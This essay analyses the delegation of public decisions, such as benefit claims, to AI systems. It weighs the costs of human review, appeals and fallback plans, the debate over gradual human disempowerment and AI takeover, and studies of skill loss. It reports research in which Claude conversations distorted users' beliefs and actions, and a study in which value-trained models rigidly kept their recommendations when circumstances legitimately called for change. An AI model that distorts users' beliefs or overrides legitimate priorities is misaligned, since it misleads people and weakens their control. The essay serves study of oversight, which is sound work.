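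Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to give a superior more subordinates than she can properly oversee, because it encourages them to believe that she won't interfere. A promise to leave them alone would work even better, but they wouldn't believe it. An AI system gets no such encouragement from an official who has to approve 400 of its decisions by five o'clock, so the overload only saves wages and weakens control.

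Aghion and Tirole also point out that company accounts put no price on headquarters' attention, which makes the activities that headquarters runs itself look better than they are. The benefits office's accounts have the opposite bias. They record officials' time as wages but omit the control it provides, so they make delegation look too favourable.

In the model, the principal is also free to change how she deals with her agent, but a ministry that buys an AI system may have less freedom. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the system, the organisation that buys it writes instructions and designs the workflow, and the people who use it ask the questions. The organisation can work only within limits set by the vendor, an arrangement Park calls stacked delegation. Managers keep the final say, but the system selects and frames the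 options, so some of the real authority passes to the vendor.

To test how tight those limits are, Park gave models 20 business dilemmas with two options each and varied the circumstances to see whether their recommendations changed. Park could test one model, an open one from Meta, both before and after the training meant to instil values such as safety and honesty. After the training, it was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, though Park could test them only after this training. Some of this rigidity is useful, since the same limits stop a system from recommending something dangerous, but a ministry cannot easily tell which of its own priorities they will also obstruct.

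The model leaves out the people whom a decision affects. Its principal weighs only her own gains, and a claimant who wrongly loses an income is neither principal nor agent. Aghion and Tirole come closest to considering such people when they discuss legal liability, reporting growing support among legal specialists for holding a superior more responsible when she oversees fewer activities, since she then has more real authority. By that reasoning, an official who signs off hundreds of AI decisions a day should bear little of the blame for a wrong one. Unless the law holds the ministry or the vendor responsible, the claimant may have nobody to hold liable.

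### When losing control is the benefit

Sometimes people delegate a decision because they don't trust themselves with it. A government that sets interest rates can promise low inflation and then cut rates before an election to create jobs. Firms and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. If the government hands the decision to an independent central bank, the promise becomes believable. The government's loss of control produces the benefit, so the two can't be separated.

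The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model works harder for the related reason that the principal has made herself unable to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole also describe weaker forms of commitment. A superior can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. A company's owners can leave decisions about layoffs to managers whose interests lie between the owners' and the workers', so the workers have less to fear.

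A government can give up the decision on interest rates without suffering the other three losses. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England publishes its reasons for each decision, so outsiders can check its work. The Bank of England Act 1998 also lets the Treasury give the bank directions in extreme economic circumstances. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement like this contingent delegation. The superior can take authority back, but doing so has serious drawbacks for her, as when a legislature impeaches a president, so she does it only when leaving the agent alone would be worse for her.

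The more it costs to take authority back, the worse a fault must be before anyone acts. If taking decisions on claims back from an AI would cost a ministry $3 million, the ministry will put up with any fault that costs it less. But a fault that wrongly denies claimants $10 million may cost the ministry nothing, or even save it money. Keeping some trained staff would make it cheaper to step in, but the ministry would still compare that cost with its own losses, not the claimants'.

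An AI system could constrain a minister as a central bank does, but this depends on who can change the system's rules. If only the legislature can change them, a minister cannot arrange for claims from marginal districts to be approved before an election. But a minister who can change them alone has more power than before automation, because no official has to agree.

### Whether disempowerment is the same act as delegation

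When an AI system decides a claim, its deciding and the officials' not deciding are the same act. Humanity's loss of control, however, is an effect of delegation rather than the sum of millions of such acts, and it depends on ownership, voting and redistribution. Two countries could have AI systems do exactly the same work. In one, every citizen owns a share of the systems, votes in fair elections and receives part of a tax on profits. In the other, 200 families own the systems and the government has stopped holding elections. Both countries have delegated the same things, but most people have power only in the first.

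Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, makes a similar point about a different danger, in which AI systems actively seize power. He distinguishes three things people might suffer. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. He argues that AI systems becoming powerful isn't enough to bring about any of these. Each also depends on further claims about the world being true, and the most radical forms require extremely powerful AI systems.

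Those who expect people to keep their power usually name a particular protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on politics, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, relies mainly on ownership. It argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn their own income, governments can tax more than half of it. The author expects fewer people to hold economic power, but sees no reason why everyone should lose it, and adds that well-designed AI could increase people's effective control by carrying out their wishes more competently than they could themselves.

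These protections may themselves depend on leverage. Jan, a commenter on the notes who writes as one of the paper's authors, replies that property and redistribution are worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce them. Formal power can also remain after real influence is gone. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has a large say in which customs it collects or how they are spent, as kings once did. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could ignore its citizens, as oil states can.

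The notes answer that all property already depends on the state, so it is unclear why living on dividends would make people more dependent than living on wages. One difference is that workers can withhold something the state needs if it mistreats them, whereas most small shareholders have only a legal claim, which the state can choose not to honour. Another commenter objects to the example of the kings. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, so the kings did not lose power gradually and quietly.

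Redistribution could also become harder to pay for. In the model from *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation moves income from labour to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Tax revenue still grows, but more slowly than output. Governments could respond by taxing capital more heavily, but they would then depend more on its owners and less on workers.

If protections do rest on leverage, disempowerment is still an effect of delegation, but one that weakens people's ability to prevent it. Reform could not make people necessary for work that AI systems do entirely, but it could make a government answer to people it does not need, for example by giving every citizen shares that the government cannot easily confiscate. People could win such a reform more easily while the government still needed them.

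### Whether relative decline harms anyone

Matthew Barnett argued in January 2025, in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that people could lose influence relative to AI systems without being worse off. Europe's aristocrats lost much of their relative power as their countries industrialised. But the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people came to live better. Barnett thinks humans could live well off property in an economy run largely by AI, as retired people live off savings. In 2024 he had made a related complaint about Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He wrote that the word "disempowerment" covers both far worse outcomes and a world where humans receive less than 1% of income but live very comfortably, which he considers acceptable.

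Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but steer less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own ends. They also describe how it could become absolute. Suppose output grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from all to a fifth. People then have twice as much to spend, but AI-run businesses spend the other four-fifths, and if those businesses want land and energy, people have to bid against them. A family might then be unable to afford a house, even if it had all the films it could watch.

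*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution owning nearly all the capital and controlling politics, but still lost their dominance. Their capital was land, while the new wealth came from factories and railways. Most of the growth went to new firms, and investors cannot easily buy shares in firms that do not exist yet. Readers of the paper disagreed about how the aristocratic families had fared. One said that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, among others. Nobody gave figures on how a typical aristocratic family fared.

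The comparison does show that a group can lose its political dominance while many of its members still live well. In Bales's terms, those aristocrats lost influence without being incapacitated. But they lost it to other people, who needed the same food, housing and legal protection. A society that served the new majority therefore met most of the aristocrats' basic needs too. AI systems need electricity and computer chips, so an economy that came to serve them would not meet people's basic needs as a side effect.

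### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that worsens it but almost none that slows it down, and that they treat the public as onlookers. People who felt threatened by new technology have organised before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

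Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's rules on employment and social insurance may soften job losses, and China's Communist Party can control both how firms use AI and what the public hears about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The prediction could also prove false if enough people believed it and made their governments restrict AI in time. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of upheaval, which the expectation of advanced AI sets off before the technology arrives.

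Jedlička's critique supports the view that disempowerment is an effect of delegating, not the same act, if people can prevent it by organising against it. But he gives better reasons to expect resistance than to expect it to succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may become stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval, and that people could still lose control permanently.

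Strikes also depend on leverage. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed scripts. Officials at the benefits office could likewise bargain for an appeal panel, or for the ministry to keep some trained staff, while a strike would still stop 1,900 decisions a week. They would lose that leverage once the system decides every claim, because a strike would no longer stop any decisions.

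## Redesigning a delegation to keep more control

The dye works fitted a filter, which cut most of the harm from each batch and used up only part of its profit. Similarly, an organisation can change how people and the AI system share the work, so that people lose less control for each dollar saved. The benefits office could have officials check some decisions, practise making them, or hear appeals. These measures cost money, so an appraiser needs to know how much control each one preserves and how much of the saving it uses up. The best evidence is about skills, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people manage without it.

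### Keeping skills while using AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes a field experiment that compared two AI maths tutors at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

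Classes differed only in what help they had during practice. Some had just their notes and textbooks. Others could also use a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had the same model with guardrails. Teachers had given it the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
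|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary AI tutor | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| AI tutor with guardrails | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor with guardrails raised practice scores by 127% and almost eliminated the loss on the exam. The remaining gap of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error also includes a loss of almost 3 points. Students who had used the ordinary tutor did not think they had learned less, so people may not notice when they fail to pick up a skill.

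The ordinary tutor was right only about half the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for answers, but they don't think its errors were the main reason for the lower exam scores. The more likely reason is that students were asking for solutions instead of working them out. The guardrails took some teacher time, because someone had to prepare notes on 57 practice problems, but the same notes served every student. Adding the guardrails did not reduce any benefit that the researchers measured. A student who wanted to finish without thinking would still prefer the ordinary tutor, and no guardrail can provide that benefit while making the student think.

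Other experiments suggest that AI does not have to reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who studied a new topic with access to AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests than those without it, and the gain persisted a week later. This was partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes an experiment in which two groups of students had the same AI tutor, but only one received questions in a personalised order. That group did about 0.15 standard deviations better on the final exam, with no extra teaching time.

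Results for adults learning at work are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when checking an AI system's work. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster, but they all finished, whereas four of the 26 without the assistant ran out of time.

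The programmers used the assistant in different ways. Four had it write all their code, took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The seven scored 26 percentage points higher with two and a half more minutes of work. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the seven may simply have been quicker learners.

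Experienced staff might also lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

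The study compared two periods rather than running an experiment, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. The AI may have weakened their skills by more than it helped them, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for everything that might have changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed about the same.

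Later studies have not confirmed the decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving when they worked without AI, and the others showed no significant change. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of such AI systems. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

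The benefit is better established, at least for finding adenomas. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that after 42 US veterans' facilities received AI devices, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while it fell slightly at 97 facilities without the devices. It is less clear whether finding more adenomas prevents more cancer. In the three-year study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) suggests that AI may distract them with trivial growths.

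The school experiment is the strongest evidence that people can keep the benefit without losing skill, because it compared two designs of the same tool in randomly formed classes. The programmers' results support the same conclusion but are much weaker evidence. None of these studies measures leverage. A programmer who uses AI to understand her code may stay just as skilled, but her employer may still need fewer programmers.

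### What human review costs

Skilled officials can catch a wrong decision only if they look at it. Suppose the AI system decides every claim for $5, and officials then decide a share *r* of the claims afresh, at the usual $50 each. The saving per claim is

saving = $45 − $50 × *r*

Reviewing 12% of claims costs $6 per claim and leaves a saving of $39. Reviewing 90% would eliminate the saving. If officials reviewed every claim, the office would spend $5 more per claim than it did before it had an AI system. Even if the system were free, the office would only break even by reviewing every claim.

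How long it takes to check a decision depends on the task, though the formula assumes it takes as long as making the decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that people can check some work, such as a mathematical proof, automatically, while open-ended research needs expensive human attention. They add that for some high-stakes tasks, monitoring an AI system could cost so much that giving the work to a person would be cheaper. Benefit claims fall in between. An official can check in a minute whether the system copied someone's earnings correctly, but has to read the file to judge whether an illness prevents that person from working.

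An official who decides 1,000 claims a year spends about two hours on each. An official who approves 400 a day, at just over a minute each, could get through all 100,000 in a year. This would cost the office $50,000, or 50 cents a claim, and the ministry could truthfully say that a human approves every decision. For the same $50,000, an official could instead spend two hours on each of 1,000 claims chosen at random. If the system gets 2% of claims wrong, the ministry could use this sample to estimate the error rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. It would then know far more about the decisions as a whole, even though nobody had looked at 99% of them.

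The precision of a random sample depends on the number of claims in it and hardly at all on how many claims the office receives. A ministry with ten million claims could estimate its error rate from the same 1,000 reviews, at half a cent per claim, so this kind of control costs less per claim as delegation grows. Correcting individual mistakes does not become cheaper in this way, because officials correct only the mistakes they see. If the system makes 2,000 errors a year and officials review 12% of claims, they will see about 240 of those errors and leave the other 1,760 uncorrected.

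Detecting rare faults requires a larger sample. If a rule wrongly excludes 100 people a year, a 1% sample has about a 37% chance of missing all of them. A 3% sample, at $1.50 per claim, cuts that chance to about 5%, provided officials recognise the fault when they see it.

The office could also direct officials to the claims that need them most. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to stop and ask a person when a request is ambiguous. If a benefits system did this, officials would find more errors per hour, but the system would not refer claims that it got wrong with confidence. The office would still need to check a random sample of claims to find those.

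How much control people keep also depends on when they oversee the AI. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an AI agent's work afterwards from monitoring it in real time and steering it. An audit is often enough when the office can undo a mistake, for example by sending someone the money it owed them, but not when a claimant has lost her flat while waiting.

### Why careful review becomes a formality

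An official who has found nothing wrong in the last 300 files has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the school experiment, and Gérard Cachon studied this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that workers who skip a careful check are making a rational calculation, because it will rarely find anything. They are not necessarily lazy or overconfident in the machine.

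The cost of getting officials to review an AI system's work carefully can rise quickly as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose that supervisors cannot tell whether an official read a file carefully or skimmed it, that a careful reading catches every error, and that an official would want $2 for the extra effort. The ministry offers a bonus for each reviewed decision that turns out to be right. If the AI system is wrong once in ten claims, an official who skims loses the bonus one time in ten, so a bonus of $20 is just enough to make careful reading worthwhile. The bonus has to be $200 if the system is wrong once in 100 claims, and $2,000 if it is wrong once in 1,000.

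The ministry would pay this bonus on nearly every reviewed claim, because nearly every decision is right. With 12% of claims reviewed and one error in 100, bonuses would add $24 per claim to the $6 for officials' time, leaving only $15 of the saving. Fines for missed errors would motivate officials equally well, but few people would take a job in which one oversight could cost them $2,000. Many real officials read carefully because they take pride in their work or care about claimants, not only for money, although a minute per file gives them little time to do so.

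The ministry could avoid most of this expense by planting errors in the files, much as airports project images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If one reviewed file in 20 contained a planted error, and the official earned $40 for catching it, careful reading would be worth the official's time. The ministry would pay an average of $2 per reviewed file, or 24 cents per claim if it reviewed 12% of claims. This cost would stay the same however reliable the AI system became. The ministry would have to deduct something for false alarms, since otherwise officials could earn the money by objecting to everything. Officials would also get most of their practice at finding the kinds of mistakes that somebody had thought to plant.

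As a system becomes more reliable, each review is also less likely to find an error. When the system is wrong in one of every 100 claims, officials spend $5,000 worth of time for each error they find. At one in 1,000, they spend $50,000, and a ministry might reasonably decide to use the money elsewhere. The better reason to keep reviewing is to notice early if the system stops being reliable. This can happen after a software update or a change in the law, and the system may then make the same mistake in thousands of claims.

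### Comparing four measures

Besides review, the office could keep control by having officials regularly decide claims by hand, letting claimants contest decisions, or preparing and testing a plan for working without the AI system. The table compares these measures by how much they reduce each of the four losses. The office and the costs are invented.

| Measure | Cost per claim | Power to decide | Ability to check | Capacity to take the work back | Leverage |
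|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a random 12% | $6.00 | Kept in reviewed claims | Large gain for the ministry | Some gain | Almost no gain |
| Manual practice on 5% | $2.25 | Kept in those claims | Some gain | Large gain, for a few staff | Slight gain |
| Appeals by 4% of claimants | $2.00 | Kept in appealed claims | Large gain for claimants | Slight gain | Almost no gain |
| Tested fallback plan | $2.52 | No gain until used | Slight gain | Large gain | Possible loss for officials |

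Reviewers can practise manually without extra work if they decide each sampled claim before they see the system's answer. They then practise the whole job, and the ministry can compare the two decisions afterwards. Reviewers who see the answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. The office would have to lock the system during practice, though. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

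Appeals avoid the problem of motivation. A woman who has wrongly lost her income will look hard for the mistake without any bonus, however rarely the system errs in other people's cases. But she needs to know the reasons for the decision, and someone must have the power to change it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that both may be missing when people rely on an AI system instead of a doctor or a lawyer.

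Appeals also miss many errors, because people who are paid too much have little reason to appeal, and people who do not know the rules may accept a wrong refusal. A random sample includes these cases, so the ministry can use it to estimate how often the system is wrong. Appeals are still useful because they give a remedy to at least some of the people outside the sample.

For the fallback plan, suppose the office keeps 16 officials, 12 to review claims and four to hear appeals. It pays 84 former officials $2,000 a year each to remain available, and another $1,000 each to come back for one week. During that week, the office switches the system off, and all 100 officials try to decide the roughly 1,900 claims that arrive. These payments total $252,000 a year, or $2.52 per claim. If the exercise works, the ministry could take over from a failing system within days instead of nine months.

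The test matters because the office cannot tell from a written plan whether the former officials still know the rules. Some will have moved away or taken jobs they cannot leave. Others will retire, and their replacements will have to learn the work. If recruits learn by watching the AI system decide claims, they may struggle to find its mistakes, like the programmers who had an assistant write their code. The office would do better to have them decide claims on their own before they see the system's answers. Nobody knows how much such practice is enough.

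### Where redesign stops working

Appeals, the fallback plan and blind review of 12% of claims would together cost $10.52 per claim, leaving the office $34.48 of its $45 saving, or about 77%. In return, the office would have a good estimate of the system's error rate, an appeal for anyone who asked, and a reasonable chance of being able to take the work back. In this example, redesigning the delegation can separate the loss of those parts of control from the benefits of delegating. The figures could be far worse for tasks that people can check only by redoing them, or whose mistakes nobody can undo.

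Officials can make exceptions only in the claims they decide. The office could therefore reserve for them the kinds of claims in which they most often make exceptions, such as those involving a recent bereavement or an unusual illness. This would preserve more discretion than reserving the same number of claims at random, but people whose claims the system classed as ordinary would still have no chance of an exception.

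The staff's leverage is even harder to preserve, because a strike by the 12 reviewers would stop reviews but not decisions. The former officials held in reserve in case the AI system fails might even weaken current staff's position, since the ministry could also call them in during a strike.

A legislature could require an official's signature before any decision took effect. One official, approving 400 claims a day at a cost of only 50 cents each, could then halt the whole office by refusing to sign. But the ministry could replace that official by the next morning, because approving a claim in a minute takes little training. To preserve the leverage that the original 100 officials had, the ministry would have to keep relying on skilled people for decisions that mattered and paying them $50 a claim.

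## Counting lost control in a cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analysis adds up the monetary value of everyone's gains and losses from a decision and compares them with what would have happened otherwise. It usually measures a loss by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to avoid it. An appraiser can value lost control this way and enter it beside the $45 per claim that the benefits office saves by delegating. But the appraiser can easily leave it out, count it twice, measure it from the wrong starting point, or ask people what it is worth after delegation has changed their minds. Some control, once lost, can never be recovered. In that case, a project may not be worth starting yet even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

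### Valuing control once

People value control partly for its results and partly for itself. For example, suppose a right of appeal would cost the benefits office $2 per claim and correct 150 wrong refusals a year. If each wrong refusal would otherwise cause $1,000 of hardship, such as debts and late rent, appeals would prevent $150,000 of hardship, or $1.50 per claim. (The unpaid benefit itself is not counted, because the treasury keeps what the claimant loses.) Suppose claimants would also pay $1 each for the chance to put their case to a person, even if they knew it would not change the outcome. Appeals are then worth $2.50 per claim, and the ministry should offer them. An appraiser who left out the $1 would value appeals at less than their cost and advise against them.

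Another appraiser might ask claimants what they would pay for a right of appeal. They would answer $2.50, because they would have both reasons in mind. Adding $1.50 for the corrected refusals would count that benefit twice and bring the total to $4, so the ministry might offer appeals even if they cost $3. To avoid this, the appraiser can use the survey figure alone, or value the results separately and ask people what control is worth to them when the results are the same.

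The wording of the survey matters too. Someone living on benefits cannot pay much for anything, so a question about willingness to pay will make their losses look small. Asking how much compensation they would want for giving up the right usually produces a higher figure. That is the better question when people already have the right and the ministry proposes to remove it.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured in the laboratory what control is worth apart from its results. One participant had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, and could hand that right to a second participant. She stated the lowest effort from the second participant at which she would hand it over, and at that level she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option amounted to a lottery with a known chance of a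 high payoff. Later, she saw the same two lotteries with no decision right attached and stated what certain sum each was worth to her.

If a participant valued the right only for its results, both lotteries would be worth the same. On average, the lottery from giving up control was worth about a sixth more, so participants had required better odds to give it up. Most of them valued the right for itself. In a follow-up in France and Japan, Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This suggests that people would also feel the loss if they handed a decision to a machine, although the experiment did not test that.

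An appraiser cannot simply add a sixth to the cost of every delegation. The participants held the right they were giving up, so they could weigh its loss themselves, as a shopper with an AI agent can. Claimants, who do not hold the right being delegated, may value being heard by a person for its own sake, but an appraiser would have to measure that separately.

### Ten offices that each look harmless

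The loss of control from one delegation often depends on how many others there are. Suppose that ten offices can each gain 10 by delegating, and that the total harm to the public is *n*² when *n* of them do. Harm might grow this way because the offices rely on one another for backup. If only one office has automated and its AI system fails, the other nine can lend it trained officials, but once all ten have automated, no office has trained officials to lend.

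| Offices that delegate | Total gain | Total harm | Net gain | Harm added by the last office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 11 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19 |

Now suppose each office commissions its own appraisal, and each appraiser compares delegation with today, when no office has delegated. Each finds a gain of 10 and a harm of 1, so all ten offices delegate. The harms in the ten appraisals add up to 10, but the true total is 100, which cancels the entire gain of 100. If only five offices had delegated, the public would have been better off by 25. Each appraiser's arithmetic was correct, but rested on the false assumption that the other nine offices would not delegate.

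If the offices decide one at a time, the error is easier to avoid. The appraiser for the sixth office can see that five have already delegated, and finds a harm of 11 against a gain of 10. This works only if the appraiser counts the harm to everyone, not just to the sixth office's own claimants, and if earlier appraisers did not commit the later offices, for example by signing a contract for all ten.

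Appraisers can also be too cautious. If each one assumed that the other nine offices would delegate, each would find a harm of 19 and advise against delegating. No office would delegate, and the public would lose the 25 it could have gained. One body, such as the treasury, can avoid both errors by appraising the ten delegations together and comparing the totals for each possible number of delegating offices. If some offices gain more than others, it can give those priority.

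The formula *n*² is invented, and nobody has measured how the loss of control grows across a real government. If each delegation caused a harm of 1 regardless of the others, the ten separate appraisals would be correct. If the first few delegations did most of the damage, separate appraisals would overstate the total. An appraiser can get some idea of the pattern by listing what the offices share. Ten offices that buy from one vendor could all suffer from the same faulty update. If harm jumps at some number of offices, a limit handles it better than a smooth curve.

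### Preferences that change with delegation

Small losses can also add up within one person's life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, warn that someone who repeatedly acts on beliefs or values that are not really their own may end up in circumstances they would not have chosen, perhaps without noticing. To measure how often AI conversations create this risk, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

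They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or with actions that conflict with their values. An AI model rated each conversation from none to severe on all three, and over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

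The rates of severe potential in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research. The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the marks were positive.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Ratings where there was potential | Ratings where there were signs that it happened |
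|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

These rates are low but vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users asked what to do or write and usually accepted the answer without persuasion. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me".

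Users liked these conversations more than average at the time, but gave lower ratings where they seemed to have adopted Claude's judgements or acted on its words. The ratings come from different conversations and probably different people, so they don't show how any one user's opinion changed. The researchers also used expressions of regret to identify many of the cases in which someone had acted, which partly explains the low ratings in that group. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from other users. The problem with regret does not apply to the finding about beliefs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, and most of them expressed no regret.

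Willingness to pay in a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on when the appraiser asks. A user might pay for help writing a breakup message tonight, then pay to undo it tomorrow. A user who now believes in a conspiracy would pay for more of the same help both today and tomorrow. People's satisfaction with a delegation is therefore weak evidence that they have lost nothing by it, even when they have had time to experience the results.

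Developers may also train AI systems on what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues took a model of the kind that scores an assistant's answers during training and tested it on 360 prompts written to invite distortion. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common distortion was, so training of this kind did little to either reward or correct the problem.

Such a shift could reverse the ministry's decision on the right of appeal. Claimants who are used to dealing with officials would pay $1 to put their case to a person. Suppose the office offers no appeals, and after ten years few claimants have ever met an official and would pay only 20 cents. Appeals would now be worth $1.70 per claim, less than the $2 they cost. An appraiser would have advised the ministry to keep appeals before automation, but would now advise against restoring them. Each recommendation is right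 given claimants' preferences at the time, but the delegation itself produced the later preferences that justify it.

People may become willing to pay less for control without having been harmed. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not regard someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered. Claimants might likewise stop valuing a hearing because they had learned that the system treats them fairly. The appraiser needs to find out why the value fell, ideally by asking people who have recently used both arrangements. It also helps to do the calculation twice, once with the preferences people had before the change and once with those they have after it. If both calculations lead to the same recommendation, the appraiser does not need to decide which preferences are right. If they lead to different ones, there is a case for an arrangement that people can still reverse.

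### The value of being able to turn back

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies what reversibility is worth when a developer might build on wild land. The developer can build later, but can never restore the wilderness. If people may learn more about what the land is worth, they have a reason to wait that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. Economists call the value of waiting quasi-option value, or often just option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

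Suppose delegation yields 10 this year. By next year the office will know whether the system works well or badly, which are equally likely. Delegation will then yield another 20 if the system works well and −30 if it works badly.

| Choice | This year | Next year, if it works well | Next year, if it works badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irreversibly | 10 | 20 | −30 | 5 |
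| Wait and learn | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Delegate reversibly | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Irreversible delegation has an expected value of 5, so a simple appraisal would approve it. But waiting is worth 10, because the office can delegate next year if the news is good and do nothing if it is bad. Delegating at once beats waiting only if the chance of a bad result is below one in three, whereas the simple appraisal would approve it at any chance below 60%.

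The best choice is to delegate reversibly. Being able to reverse the decision adds 15 to the value of delegating now, but the office should pay at most 10 for it, because at any higher cost waiting would be better. The fallback plan and the retained staff described earlier are ways to keep the delegation reversible, and an appraiser can compare their cost with that limit.

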